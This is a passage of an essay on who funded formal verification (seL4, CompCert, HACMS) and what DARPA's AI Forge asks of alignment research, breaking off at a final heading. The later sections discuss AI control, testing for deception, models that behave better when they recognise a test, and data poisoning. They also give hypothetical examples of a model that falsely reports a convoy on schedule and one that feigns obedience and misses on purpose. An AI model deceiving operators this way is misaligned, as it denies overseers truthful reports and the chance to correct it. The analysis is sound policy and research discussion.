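This is a poor measure, however, because the theorem proved about a line of code can be weak or strong. Heiser gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. Proving only that the output is in ascending order takes much less work than also proving that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, even though the code is identical. The developers of the Encrypted Packet Interface proved selected properties of their program. The seL4 team worked at about the same speed but proved a much stronger result, that the kernel's specification allowed every behaviour of its C code.

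Heiser also cites a finding by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. He gives figures for three verified kernels whose developers guided the proofs by hand, and these allow a fairer comparison:

| System | Specification (thousands of lines) | Proof (thousands of lines) | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4.9 | 165 | 6.9 |
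| SeKVM | 1.7 | 24 | 8.3 |
| CertiKOS | 1.4 | 95 | 48 |

seL4 looks the least efficient of the three systems by the usual measure, lines of proof per line of code, but is the most efficient after adjusting for the length of its specification. Three systems are too few to establish a law, and Heiser has an interest in the result. The reasoning is sensible, though, because a longer specification means more conditions, and each must hold under more kinds of operation.

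If proof effort grows with the square of specification length, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take 100 times the work to prove in one piece, or 1,100 person-years. Ten independent pieces of seL4's size would take 110 person-years in total. Real pieces are never fully independent, so the saving would be smaller, but this difference explains why HACMS relied so heavily on dividing systems up.

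CompCert, a compiler, was easier to verify than a microkernel. Its developer, Xavier Leroy, could state its correctness briefly, since the compiled program must behave as the source program does. He could also prove each of the compiler's more than ten stages separately. Code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. A microkernel has a long specification, and almost every part of the kernel depends on the others.

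Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a new kernel would take six person-years if a team repeated the work with the tools already built. They put the cost at $362 a line for seL4 and $127 a line for a repeat, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software at EAL 6 of the Common Criteria. The comparison favors seL4 because the team's figures don't include a formal evaluation.

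Verified software also no longer had to be much slower than unverified software. UCLA's team had simplified its kernel for the sake of proof, which made it ten times slower. The verified seL4 kernel took 227 processor cycles to send a basic message, compared with 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

Peter Neumann had objected that a vendor would be several versions ahead by the time anyone finished a full proof. The seL4 team partly answered this by keeping its proof up to date for years and having a computer recheck it after every change. A small new system call took a day to write and about a week to prove. But one change to how the kernel handles replies, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to reverify because it broke conditions the rest of the proof depended on.

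### Why verified software stayed rare

Fisher and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles. Proofs could rest on false assumptions, as the bugs in CompCert had shown. Too few people could do the work, and a 2006 study had estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. Verified systems also tended to arrive late or with features missing. Fisher and colleagues expected that full proofs would always cost too much for some products, such as online entertainment, unless regulators, courts or insurers demanded them.

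They advised other projects to verify only the code that security depends on, and to develop the proof alongside the program. Verifying existing code is harder because the verifiers must first work out what it was supposed to do. This is a problem for the military, since most of its software already exists.

They hoped that procurement would create the missing demand. If military agencies required proofs in their contracts, companies would have to learn to produce them and could then use the skill on civilian products such as insulin pumps. Walker had wanted something similar in 1978 but failed for lack of government buyers.

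In the third phase the researchers worked on transition, DARPA's term for moving results into systems in use. They studied ground robots, kits that let military trucks drive themselves, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. For each study they reported which HACMS tools might help, and for some they also built a working example on part of the system. Warwick reported in *Darpa Blocks Cyberattacks on Unmanned Little Bird In Flight* that Rockwell Collins, which had worked on both aircraft, had begun taking the techniques to Defense Department programmes.

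In August 2021 DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to try to take it over. Air Force Magazine reported that nobody succeeded, although DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, in line with safety regulations. This adds a little to the earlier evidence, since a crowd may think of attacks that a hired team does not. But convention visitors have far less time than the hired team's six weeks, and no obligation to keep trying.

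DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* describes two of the research programmes the agency funded after HACMS. Both deal with problems that HACMS had exposed. SafeDocs produced verified parsers, the routines that read incoming data and that attackers often exploit. PROVERS is addressing the shortage of proof experts by developing tools that guide engineers without that expertise and reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change.

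Adoption was slower. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, told a conference on aircraft maintenance that the methods were ready for real use and had reached many separate offices in the Defense Department. But according to Aviation Week, she said the agency had not worked out how to "blanket the community" with them. She compared the problem to vaccination, which works best when nearly everyone has it. She also suggested that wide use could remove 80% to 90% of the Pentagon's cyber vulnerabilities, though this was a forecast, and her agency was promoting the tools.

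The most concrete commitment came in June 2025, when the Air Force agreed to use the tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) presents this as the first of several projects that DARPA and the armed services will fund jointly, each lasting about 24 months. The projects will measure the cost, time and expertise that adoption requires. Testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and DARPA hopes to shorten that by finding problems earlier. The Navy, the Army and NASA were also planning projects.

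This arrangement fixes part of what went wrong with the Orange Book. The Air Force is helping to pay and has an aircraft that needs the result, whereas Honeywell and DEC had to build first and look for customers afterwards. But the Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there, so a success might not carry over to harder cases. The tools are also meant for existing code, contrary to the advice from HACMS, and the project will show whether they are now good enough for that.

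It is harder to establish what had reached service by December 2026. seL4 is used in aerospace and connected devices. DARPA has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and reports that many of its tools have gone to the armed services for further development and operational use. It does not name a front-line weapon that depends on them, which may be partly due to secrecy. If the Reaper project stays on schedule, it will produce results around the middle of 2027, ten years after HACMS ended.

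## How much foundational research is owed to security agencies

DARPA was willing to start HACMS in 2012 because two substantial pieces of verified software already existed, the seL4 microkernel and the CompCert compiler. Public money from Australia and France had paid for most of the work on both. This counts against premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that security agencies produced foundational work others would not have paid for.

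"Foundational" here means that people could build on the work outside the sponsor's mission. SCOMP does not qualify, because very little came out of it except a newer SCOMP. A prover that security researchers used in the 1970s and a chip manufacturer used in the 1990s does. These are the main candidates:

| Line of work | Main early payers | Original purpose | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer–Moore prover to ACL2 | British research money, then the US Navy and NSF | Automatic proofs about programs | Checking processors |
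| SRI's methods to PVS | NSA, then SRI itself | Secure operating systems | Aviation research at NASA |
| Noninterference | Probably US defence contracts | An exact definition of secrecy | Checking cryptographic code |
| LCF to HOL and Isabelle | ARPA, then a British research council | Proofs about programs | Processors, mathematics, seL4 |
| seL4 | Australian government | A fast kernel with a proof | Military and civilian devices |
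| CompCert | French government | Compiling critical software | Industrial control software |

Researchers' acknowledgements are the best guide to who paid for their work, but they are incomplete. NSA grantees could not openly name their sponsor. Klein and colleagues named only Australian funding in their 2014 overview of the seL4 proofs, although American grants had supported some of those proofs.

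### Boyer–Moore, PVS and noninterference

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore wrote their first prover at the University of Edinburgh in the early 1970s, with British research money and no military purpose. It was good at induction. For example, it could prove that joining list a to list b, and then joining the result to c, gives the same list as joining a to the combination of b and c. Because the definition of "joining" works through its first list one item at a time, the prover tried induction on a and completed the proof without help. Gordon (2015) wrote in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* that ACL2, the prover's modern successor, can automatically prove theorems that take many manual steps in some rival tools.

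American defence money came later. In their papers from SRI, Boyer and Moore thanked the Office of Naval Research and the NSF, and DARPA later helped pay for ACL2. The Office of Naval Research supports many kinds of basic science, so its grants were military money but not clearly security money. In 1995 Moore and two colleagues used ACL2 to prove that the division routine in AMD's K5 processor was correct. AMD had good reason to want the proof, because a division error in the Pentium chip had just cost AMD's rival Intel $475 million.

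The Boyer–Moore provers were also tied to security work. In 1989 William Bevier published a proof of KIT, a kernel of 320 assembly instructions. Klein (2009) considers this the first real, completed proof of a kernel's implementation, though KIT was highly idealised.

PVS has a closer connection to the security agencies. The specification method HDM came out of PSOS, which the NSA paid for. SRI's researchers built an enhanced version of HDM in the 1980s, then used their experience with both versions to write PVS from scratch. According to their manuals, SRI itself paid for the initial development of PVS. NASA, the NSF, DARPA and research offices of the Navy and Air Force paid for later improvements.

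PVS has powerful built-in algorithms, and Gordon says it needed less human effort than provers in his own tradition. NASA has used it to check methods for keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The NSA had paid for the researchers' early experience, on an operating system project concerned with classified files, but not for PVS itself.

Noninterference means that nothing a High user does may affect what a Low user sees. Goguen and Meseguer published the definition at SRI in 1982, and SRI colleagues had used a similar idea in 1977 to analyse the designs of secure systems. SRI's computer scientists relied heavily on defence contracts, so the military very probably funded the work.

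The definition cost little to produce, however, because it took only two people's time. The sponsors contributed more by supplying the problem. Only the military had a pressing reason to ask whether one program could signal to another by locking a file.

Civilians later found their own reasons to want noninterference. Cryptographic software can leak a key if its running time depends on the key's digits. Programmers now use tools to check that no timing an outsider can measure depends on the key, which is noninterference with the key in place of High.

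### LCF and the Science Research Council

*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, 2019) traces today's interactive provers to two tools from the 1970s, the Boyer–Moore prover and Edinburgh LCF. The developers of seL4 and CompCert each used a descendant of LCF.

Before designing LCF, Robin Milner wrote an automatic prover in Swansea and found that it could do very little. He decided that a computer should help a person find a proof instead of searching alone. He built the first version of LCF at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory around 1971. ARPA (now DARPA) was the laboratory's main sponsor, but it was supporting artificial intelligence in general, not computer security.

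Milner moved to Edinburgh in 1973 and started again with money from the UK Science Research Council. His computer at Stanford had about one megabyte of memory, which a long proof could fill. He therefore wanted a program that kept theorems and discarded their proofs, but then users would need some other reason to trust the theorems. He solved this by making "theorem" a protected type of data in a new programming language, ML. A program can create a theorem in only two ways:

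```
start from an axiom
apply a rule of logic to existing theorems,
    e.g. from "A implies B" and "A", make "B"
```

ML rejects any program that would create a theorem without using a small core of axioms and rules. Users can therefore write their own proof strategies of any length. A faulty strategy may fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the core is correct. This makes the work foundational, because strangers can add to the tool without anyone having to trust them.

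The same council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, paid for the next version, Cambridge LCF. Its developer, Paulson, recalls in *Memories* (2022) that nobody cared about it because interest in its underlying theory had died. But Mike Gordon turned the code into HOL, a prover for checking hardware designs, and Gérard Huet used it in France for early experiments that led to Coq, the prover used to verify CompCert. Paulson later created Isabelle, the prover used to verify seL4.

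Defence bodies appeared in this line mainly as customers. A British military laboratory used Gordon's notation to specify a processor called Viper, and Australia's defence science organisation, DSTO, supported HOL's documentation. DSTO also supported a check of HOL's foundations, after two users had found a serious fault. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, explains that the prover let users define a constant by a formula that depended on an unspecified type. Suppose a user defined a constant c like this:

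```
c  =  "any two things of type T are equal"
```

If T has only one member, c is true. If T is the type of truth values, which has two members, c is false. A user could choose T both ways, prove that true equals false, and from that prove anything in HOL. A simple restriction on definitions fixed this. The logician Andrew Pitts then proved on paper that the corrected rules could not cause a contradiction. This was a valuable contribution from a defence sponsor, but HOL already existed and had users.

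Most later uses were unrelated to defence. Researchers have used LCF's descendants to check an early ARM processor, the four colour theorem and Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to stack spheres, which 12 referees could not fully check. ML's type system also influenced Java and C#.

### Who paid for seL4 and CompCert

The seL4 project began in 2004 at NICTA, an Australian research institute. According to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, the team aimed to build a verified kernel no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. They completed the correctness proof on 29 July 2009, three years before HACMS began. In the paper announcing the result, Klein acknowledges only Australian government funding.

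In *Acknowledgements*, the Trustworthy Systems researchers say they could not have succeeded without Isabelle's maturity. They also thank NICTA's executives, who "saw through our strange formulas" and supported the project from the start. They shared some verification technology with Verisoft, a German project.

American security research had some influence too. Klein writes that the seL4 approach mirrors work at UCLA in the 1970s, which also tried to prove that a kernel behaved exactly as specified. DARPA helped fund the UCLA work, which was never finished.

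US defence money reached seL4 itself soon after the correctness proof. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) describes a grant from the US Air Force's Asian research office that ran from June 2010 to September 2012. The grant partly funded the secrecy proof and a proof that programs cannot alter data without permission. When the grant ended, the secrecy proof covered about 98% of the kernel. Secrecy could not be proved for the rest, which handled scheduling and interrupts, so Andronick and colleagues concluded that they would have to modify the kernel.

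The US Army supported some of the work that completed the secrecy proof in 2013. Trustworthy Systems also lists information flow, compiler correctness and ARM's hardware support for guest operating systems among its HACMS activities.

American money could have paid for at most about 27% of the work on seL4. According to the 2014 record of effort, the work that followed the original proof took 8.5 of the project's roughly 31 person-years.

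The American share was smaller than this because Australian money supported the same work. The estimate would be wrong only if the original proof also had an unacknowledged American sponsor, which is unlikely because the team was open about its Air Force grants.

CompCert's funding is simpler. Leroy (2009) acknowledged a grant from the Agence Nationale de la Recherche, France's civilian research agency, which Inria's *Grants and contracts* dates to 2005–2008. Testing usually catches the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's, because testers run the compiled program, but a proof about source code can't rule out errors the compiler introduces afterwards. This matters most to people who already take great care over their programs, such as aircraft manufacturers. A French aerospace research foundation later paid Leroy's group to work on related tools. MTU, a German engine manufacturer,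 has used CompCert for software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

So France had a civilian industry that wanted this kind of assurance, and Australia had an institute willing to take a risk. Neither country's programme depended on the Orange Book or on DARPA's opinion of formal methods. DARPA quickly encouraged the use of the results once they existed. In December 2014 it invited small American companies to develop secure components for seL4, which Gernot Heiser (2014) saw as an attempt to build an "ecosystem" around the kernel. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) reports that by 2020 one communication device built on seL4 was approved for defence use at classifications up to secret, and other developers were working on medical devices and self-driving cars.

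Civilian sponsors can lose interest too, much as the US Air Force did in 1976. In 2021 Data61, the Australian government body that had absorbed NICTA, dropped the seL4 group. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reports that the University of New South Wales gave the group enough funding for about half a year of stability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had not started this work, but it was funding the group's research by 2022, as UNSW (2022) announced. The civilian Australian Research Council paid for a later secrecy proof on a new type of processor.

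### The argument over military physics

Nobody can test how much of the foundational research in formal methods would have been done in the 1970s without the NSA. Historians of physics have argued over a similar question, because the US military paid for much of American physics after 1945.

Paul Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, argued that security-agency funding changed what physics was about by drawing physicists towards the techniques and devices that the armed services wanted, while the physicists still believed they were following their own interests. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. Daniel Kevles (1990), in *Cold War and Hot Physics*, objected that we can't say physics was diverted unless we know where it would otherwise have gone. He thought it had no true course to be diverted from, because physics is whatever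 physicists do.

Forman's argument fits some of the history of verification well. American researchers spent years on classification levels and covert channels, and it is hard to believe that so many would have chosen these topics without a military sponsor. But a sponsor's influence on the choice of topic does not show either that the field lost something better or that it gained anything, and premise 2 requires a gain.

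Kevles's objection makes it harder to claim either kind of effect. Taken strictly, it would rule out any estimate of what the agencies added, which seems too pessimistic for verification because a partial comparison exists. British, French and Australian groups worked on program proof during the same decades with mostly civilian money. They concentrated on provers, hardware, compilers and proving a kernel fully correct, and produced little on information flow until the seL4 group took it up, partly with American grants.

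The comparison with European and Australian work is imperfect because that work had ties to American research. Milner developed his first LCF in an ARPA laboratory, Boyer and Moore took their prover from Edinburgh to California, and the seL4 team learned from UCLA. Without American security research, the European and Australian work would have been somewhat different. The comparison is good evidence that civilian sponsors would pay for provers and verified software, but weaker evidence about how soon they would have got results on their own.

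### Does defence research attract private money?

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied many industries and found that government research funding increased private research spending. If the funding had merely replaced what companies would have spent, the agencies would have added little. When a government increased its research funding in an industry or a company by 10%, private research spending there rose by 5% to 6% on average. Private research in the same industry also increased in other countries.

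Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway. To account for this, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend largely on wars and politics and much less on any one industry's prospects. Their data covered industries across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and companies in France.

This is better evidence about cause and effect than any single history can offer, but it is about averages. The percentages also conceal how much depends on the size of private spending to begin with. If a 10% rise in government money brings a 5% rise in private money, then:

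```
extra private dollars per public dollar  =  0.5 × (private spending ÷ government spending)

private spending 4 times the government's:       0.5 × 4    =  $2.00
private spending a tenth of the government's:    0.5 × 0.1  =  $0.05
```

Verification research in the 1980s was probably closer to the second example. DEC paid for its own VAX kernel, but few other companies spent much on proof. The study covered whole industries, so its average would be hard to apply to such a small field anyway.

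The study also measured private spending, but governments paid for most of the work on LCF, seL4 and CompCert. Its finding about other countries therefore does not show that American defence research encouraged Australia to fund seL4. The study does make it less plausible that defence money simply pushes out companies that would have done the same work, which is one criticism of premise 2.

### Which advances needed security money

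The strongest examples of research that needed security-agency funding are noninterference and the early study of covert channels. No civilian sponsor in 1982 had much use for either. Without that funding, someone would probably still have reached a similar definition of noninterference by the late 1990s, when people began running programs from strangers on the internet. The funding therefore produced the definition perhaps 15 years sooner, though that figure is a guess.

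Security and other defence money sped up a larger group of advances. PVS would probably have come later, or from somewhere else, if the NSA had not spent years supporting verification at SRI. ACL2 began as a British civilian project, but American military grants helped keep it going for decades. The seL4 team would have wanted security proofs anyway, as the natural next step, but American grants helped it finish them within four years of the correctness proof. ARPA's support for Milner at Stanford may have saved him a year or two, though security was not the reason for that support.

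The agencies used CompCert, Isabelle, Coq and the correctness proof of seL4, but did not produce them. Their work was still worthwhile, because a kernel improves security only when it is used, and HACMS demonstrated seL4 publicly and paid for features that real vehicles needed. But these four are the most impressive products of the field, and they would almost certainly exist even if DARPA had never funded verification after the UCLA project.

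Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about verification, but a weaker version holds up. Security agencies paid for one important body of theory that others had no reason to want, and they helped several research groups survive long enough to produce tools for everyone else.

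## What alignment research is asked to deliver under a defence mandate

The security agencies' most useful contribution to research on noninterference and covert channels was a problem that nobody else had much reason to study. AI Forge also began with a list of problems, and that list is the best evidence so far of what its sponsors want from alignment research.

In July 2025 the AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with the NSF and the testing centre at NIST as partners. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to turn these topics into research problems. Eight AI companies attended, as did chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The resulting DARPA report, *AI Forge*, came out in June and sets out 15 challenges, five for each topic. It does not name the companies, and its list of participants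 does not mention the universities that are supposed to do the research.

DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is a modern version of premise 2, that security agencies pay for work that others would not. The argument is convincing for some of the challenges, such as keeping an AI agent from mixing data of different classification levels. It is less convincing for others, such as explaining why an agent made a mistake, because a bank that lets an agent move money also wants that explanation and the leading AI companies already employ interpretability researchers.

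### From fifteen challenges to nine

The interpretability challenges call for explanations that let operators predict what a model will do. Suppose a model flags ships as hostile, and one of its internal signals is strong whenever it does so. To find out whether the signal causes the decision or merely accompanies it, researchers can switch the signal off and run the model again. If the number of ships flagged out of 100 falls from 90 to 88, the signal hardly matters, but if it falls to 10, the signal is an important cause. DARPA wants causal tests like this to work outside the laboratory and to show how a model's internal mechanisms will behave under stress.

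Other interpretability challenges deal with agents that go wrong only after many steps, and with automatic explanations that sound fluent but misdescribe what the model did.

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". It wants people to be able to specify goals accurately, prevent unintended behaviour, correct a system quickly and maintain oversight as AI becomes more capable. It also wants models to recognise the limits of their competence and ask for help when the stakes are high. Researchers often reserve "control" for measures that work even if a model's goals are bad, so DARPA's definition includes much of what they would call alignment.

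The control challenges also cover testing, which is difficult even when a system is not trying to fool anyone. If the chance of a serious failure on each mission is p, the chance that n test missions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough successes in a row that a system with p = 1 in 10,000 would manage them only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05
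n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 test missions without a failure
```

Even 30,000 successes would prove little if the tests did not resemble real missions, or if the system behaved better because it had recognised a test. DARPA raises both problems. It wants testers to look for deception and goals that drift over time, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. Much of this could also appear in an alignment research agenda unrelated to defence.

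The military purpose is clearer under adversarial robustness, which deals with poisoned training data, attackers who keep probing a system, and groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members. One challenge concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use and an enemy could gradually corrupt it by feeding it bad data. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make the technique secure, so a proposal to show that the risks were too great would not fit the challenge.

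DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, reports in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* that by late October 2026 DARPA had reduced the 15 challenges to nine and added AI assurance as a fourth topic. The new topic's two challenges are to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise and to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time".

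Both have close predecessors under interpretability and control in the June report, so the fourth topic is partly a rearrangement. But the words "over time" matter, because AI developers update their models far more often than DEC updated its operating systems. An assurance case that covered only one version, as an Orange Book rating did, would soon be useless.

### One year and $1.5 million

AI Forge's research projects, called Project Ventures, last up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information published with the challenges. For the first cycle, however, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million per project, which covers labour and overhead but not computing costs. The programme also provides access to frontier models through the cloud.

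An AI Forge project is capped at $1.5 million, which pays for six person-years at an assumed $250,000 each, about half the work that went into proving seL4 correct. The HACMS Air Team spent about $4 million a year, well over twice that cap. A small interpretability team can often get a publishable result within a year. Work like LCF or seL4 would need successive awards, and the challenges might change before the team could apply again.

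It is unclear whether anyone has received an award yet. The August 2026 version of GovSignals' page listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The later page with the revised challenges listed no awards either. The sponsors may have chosen teams without announcing them, since they negotiate a subcontract with each winner before the project starts. Even a team that started a full-length project in December 2026 would not demonstrate its results until about the end of 2027.

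The terms on publication are far more open than the NSA's were in the 1970s. GovSignals says that teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the work, including companies, foreign governments and critics of the Pentagon. The projects also have to qualify as fundamental research.

The rules on participants are stricter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals can take part, even as technical leads, but need approval before their team presents its proposal at a "Pitch Day". Permanent residents must also complete the foreign-participant paperwork. These rules could be a burden in a field where many graduate students and researchers at American universities come from abroad.

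Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. This gives the University of California, Berkeley, with its large AI faculty, as many chances to lead a project as a small college. Berkeley's researchers can still join other universities' teams, but its administrators have to choose which of the researchers' ideas to submit, and they may prefer one that seems low-risk. If all 129 institutions applied and five won, the success rate would be about 4%. Only universities and military academies can lead a project, so independent research groups, which do a good deal of alignment work, would have to join as subcontractors.

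If DARPA made ten awards a year at the first cycle's cap, AI Forge would spend $15 million a year on projects. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), with contributions from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, and had awarded its first 60 grants to researchers in eight countries. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical AI safety research.

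These totals cover different periods and somewhat different kinds of research, but AI Forge is one funder among several, and perhaps not the largest. AI companies may well spend more than all three, though they don't usually publish the figures. A company with 100 alignment researchers, at an assumed $500,000 each per year, would spend $50 million a year before paying for computing.

AI Forge is also small by DARPA's standards. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts spending on AI Next, an earlier AI campaign, at more than $2 billion from 2018. Ten AI Forge projects at the cap would cost less than 1% of that. AI Next covered AI of all kinds, and DARPA also funds related work elsewhere, including CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning. Still, the Pentagon has so far spent much more on making AI useful than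 it has promised to AI Forge, which aims to make AI trustworthy.

### Whose intent?

DARPA writes that many AI failures are "failures of intent" and names two causes that alignment researchers have studied for years. The first is goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people wanted. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where a model does well in training but does the wrong thing in a new situation.

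Take the unmanned helicopter with orders to photograph a bridge. If its developers reward the model for every sharp picture that shows part of the bridge, it may learn to take hundreds of pictures of one pillar. That is misspecification, and a better reward would fix it. Now suppose the reward is right, but the bridge was the largest structure in view on every training flight. The model could have learned either of two rules:

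```
Rule learned                            Training flights    Mission near a dam
photograph the bridge                   bridge              bridge
photograph the largest structure        bridge              dam
```

Both rules earn full marks in training, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one the model has learned. Interpretability research might let them find out before the helicopter reaches the dam, which both DARPA and the alignment field want.

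DARPA also calls it "internal misalignment" when an agent's learned goals "diverge from operator intent", and it wants verifiable evidence of a model's "adherence to operator intent". Elsewhere the report refers to "true human intent", and at the end to AI whose performance is "aligned with our national security interests". Humanity, the operator and the United States may want different things, and the report does not discuss what a model should do when they conflict.

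Following operator intent is also a goal of alignment research outside defence. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, wrote in 2018 that an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He wanted to separate the technical problem of getting a system to try from the question of what it should be used for. This separation makes good sense, because nobody can make an AI follow the right values without first being able to make it follow any. But his definition leaves open whether the operator's wishes are good, and a military operator's wishes can have unusually serious consequences.

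The Pentagon's law of war manual treats an order to fire on the survivors of a sunken ship as clearly illegal. A model that adheres to operator intent will fire if "the operator" is the officer who gives the order, but should refuse if it is the department, whose rules forbid such attacks. The June report does not discuss unlawful orders, so it does not settle which reading applies. Treating the department as the operator would protect the survivors from a rogue officer, but perhaps not from an order from the top of the department.

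HACMS treated every command from a legitimate operator as acceptable. That was reasonable for a flight computer, which could not judge whether an order was lawful. An AI model that can interpret a complicated order can often recognise that the order is illegal, so its developers have to decide what it should do in that case.

Defence agencies and alignment researchers disagree less about deception. Suppose a model that plans supply convoys calculates that one will be late but reports that everything is on schedule, because its training rewarded good news. The commander wanted the truth, so the model has violated operator intent, and alignment researchers would call it misaligned too. DARPA specifically wants testers to probe for deception.

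A model might also deceive its operator for a good reason, such as by pretending to obey the order to fire and then missing on purpose. Operator intent rules this out, and many alignment researchers would also prefer an open refusal, because people cannot safely rely on a model that lies whenever it thinks it knows better. If the model refuses openly, the operator at least learns what it will not do, and someone else has a chance to review the order.

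Better adherence to operator intent can protect third parties only from harm the operator would object to. For example, an operator might tell an AI system to jam enemy drones, and the system might pick a frequency that nearby ambulances are using. If the operator had not thought of the ambulances and would have objected, the system has misunderstood the order, and DARPA's research on unintended behaviour should help. If the operator knew about the ambulances and accepted the harm, the system has done what the operator wanted, and following intent more closely would not help the patients. The law of war may or may not allow the harm, depending on how serious it is compared with the military advantage.

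This matters less for the research itself than one might expect, because a method that reliably makes a model follow its operator could probably also make it follow a rule against firing on survivors, much as Bell and LaPadula's induction worked for any condition. But somebody has to write that rule and test whether models can recognise the cases it covers, and none of the June challenges explicitly includes this work. The Orange Book's sponsors left similar gaps when they concentrated on confidentiality.

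### Anthropic and the Department of War

In January 2026, the month of the AI Forge workshop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude AI models in military operations since 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

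Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March the department formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

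The government normally uses this label to keep out suppliers that might expose it to spying or sabotage. The initial orders applied beyond the department's own systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on unrelated work.

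The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which have had opposite results so far. In August the California court set aside the supply chain risk designation made under one of the laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation". The court called the administrative record for the government's actions "slim".

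On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

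On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

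Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put the government's case in April, when he wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (reported in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander has good reason to worry about a system that might stop working mid-operation because its supplier disapproves. Voters can also remove a president but not a company's board.

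Anthropic's side can argue that a supplier may decide what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Amodei was concerned that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

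The department and Anthropic disagreed about uses that may be lawful but that the developer considers wrong or too dangerous. Neither asked for a model that would carry out unlawful orders, since the department's terms covered only lawful use. Operator intent favours the department if it is taken to mean the department's intent. Alignment does not automatically favour Anthropic, because a developer's values, like the department's intent, are only one candidate for what should govern a model.

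Some of AI Forge's research could reduce the mistrust. One control challenge is to produce a verifiable record of what has changed between versions of a system. With such a record, a supplier could prove to the department that it had not changed the model's design. The two sides would still have to agree on what the model may refuse.

### Should alignment researchers take the money?

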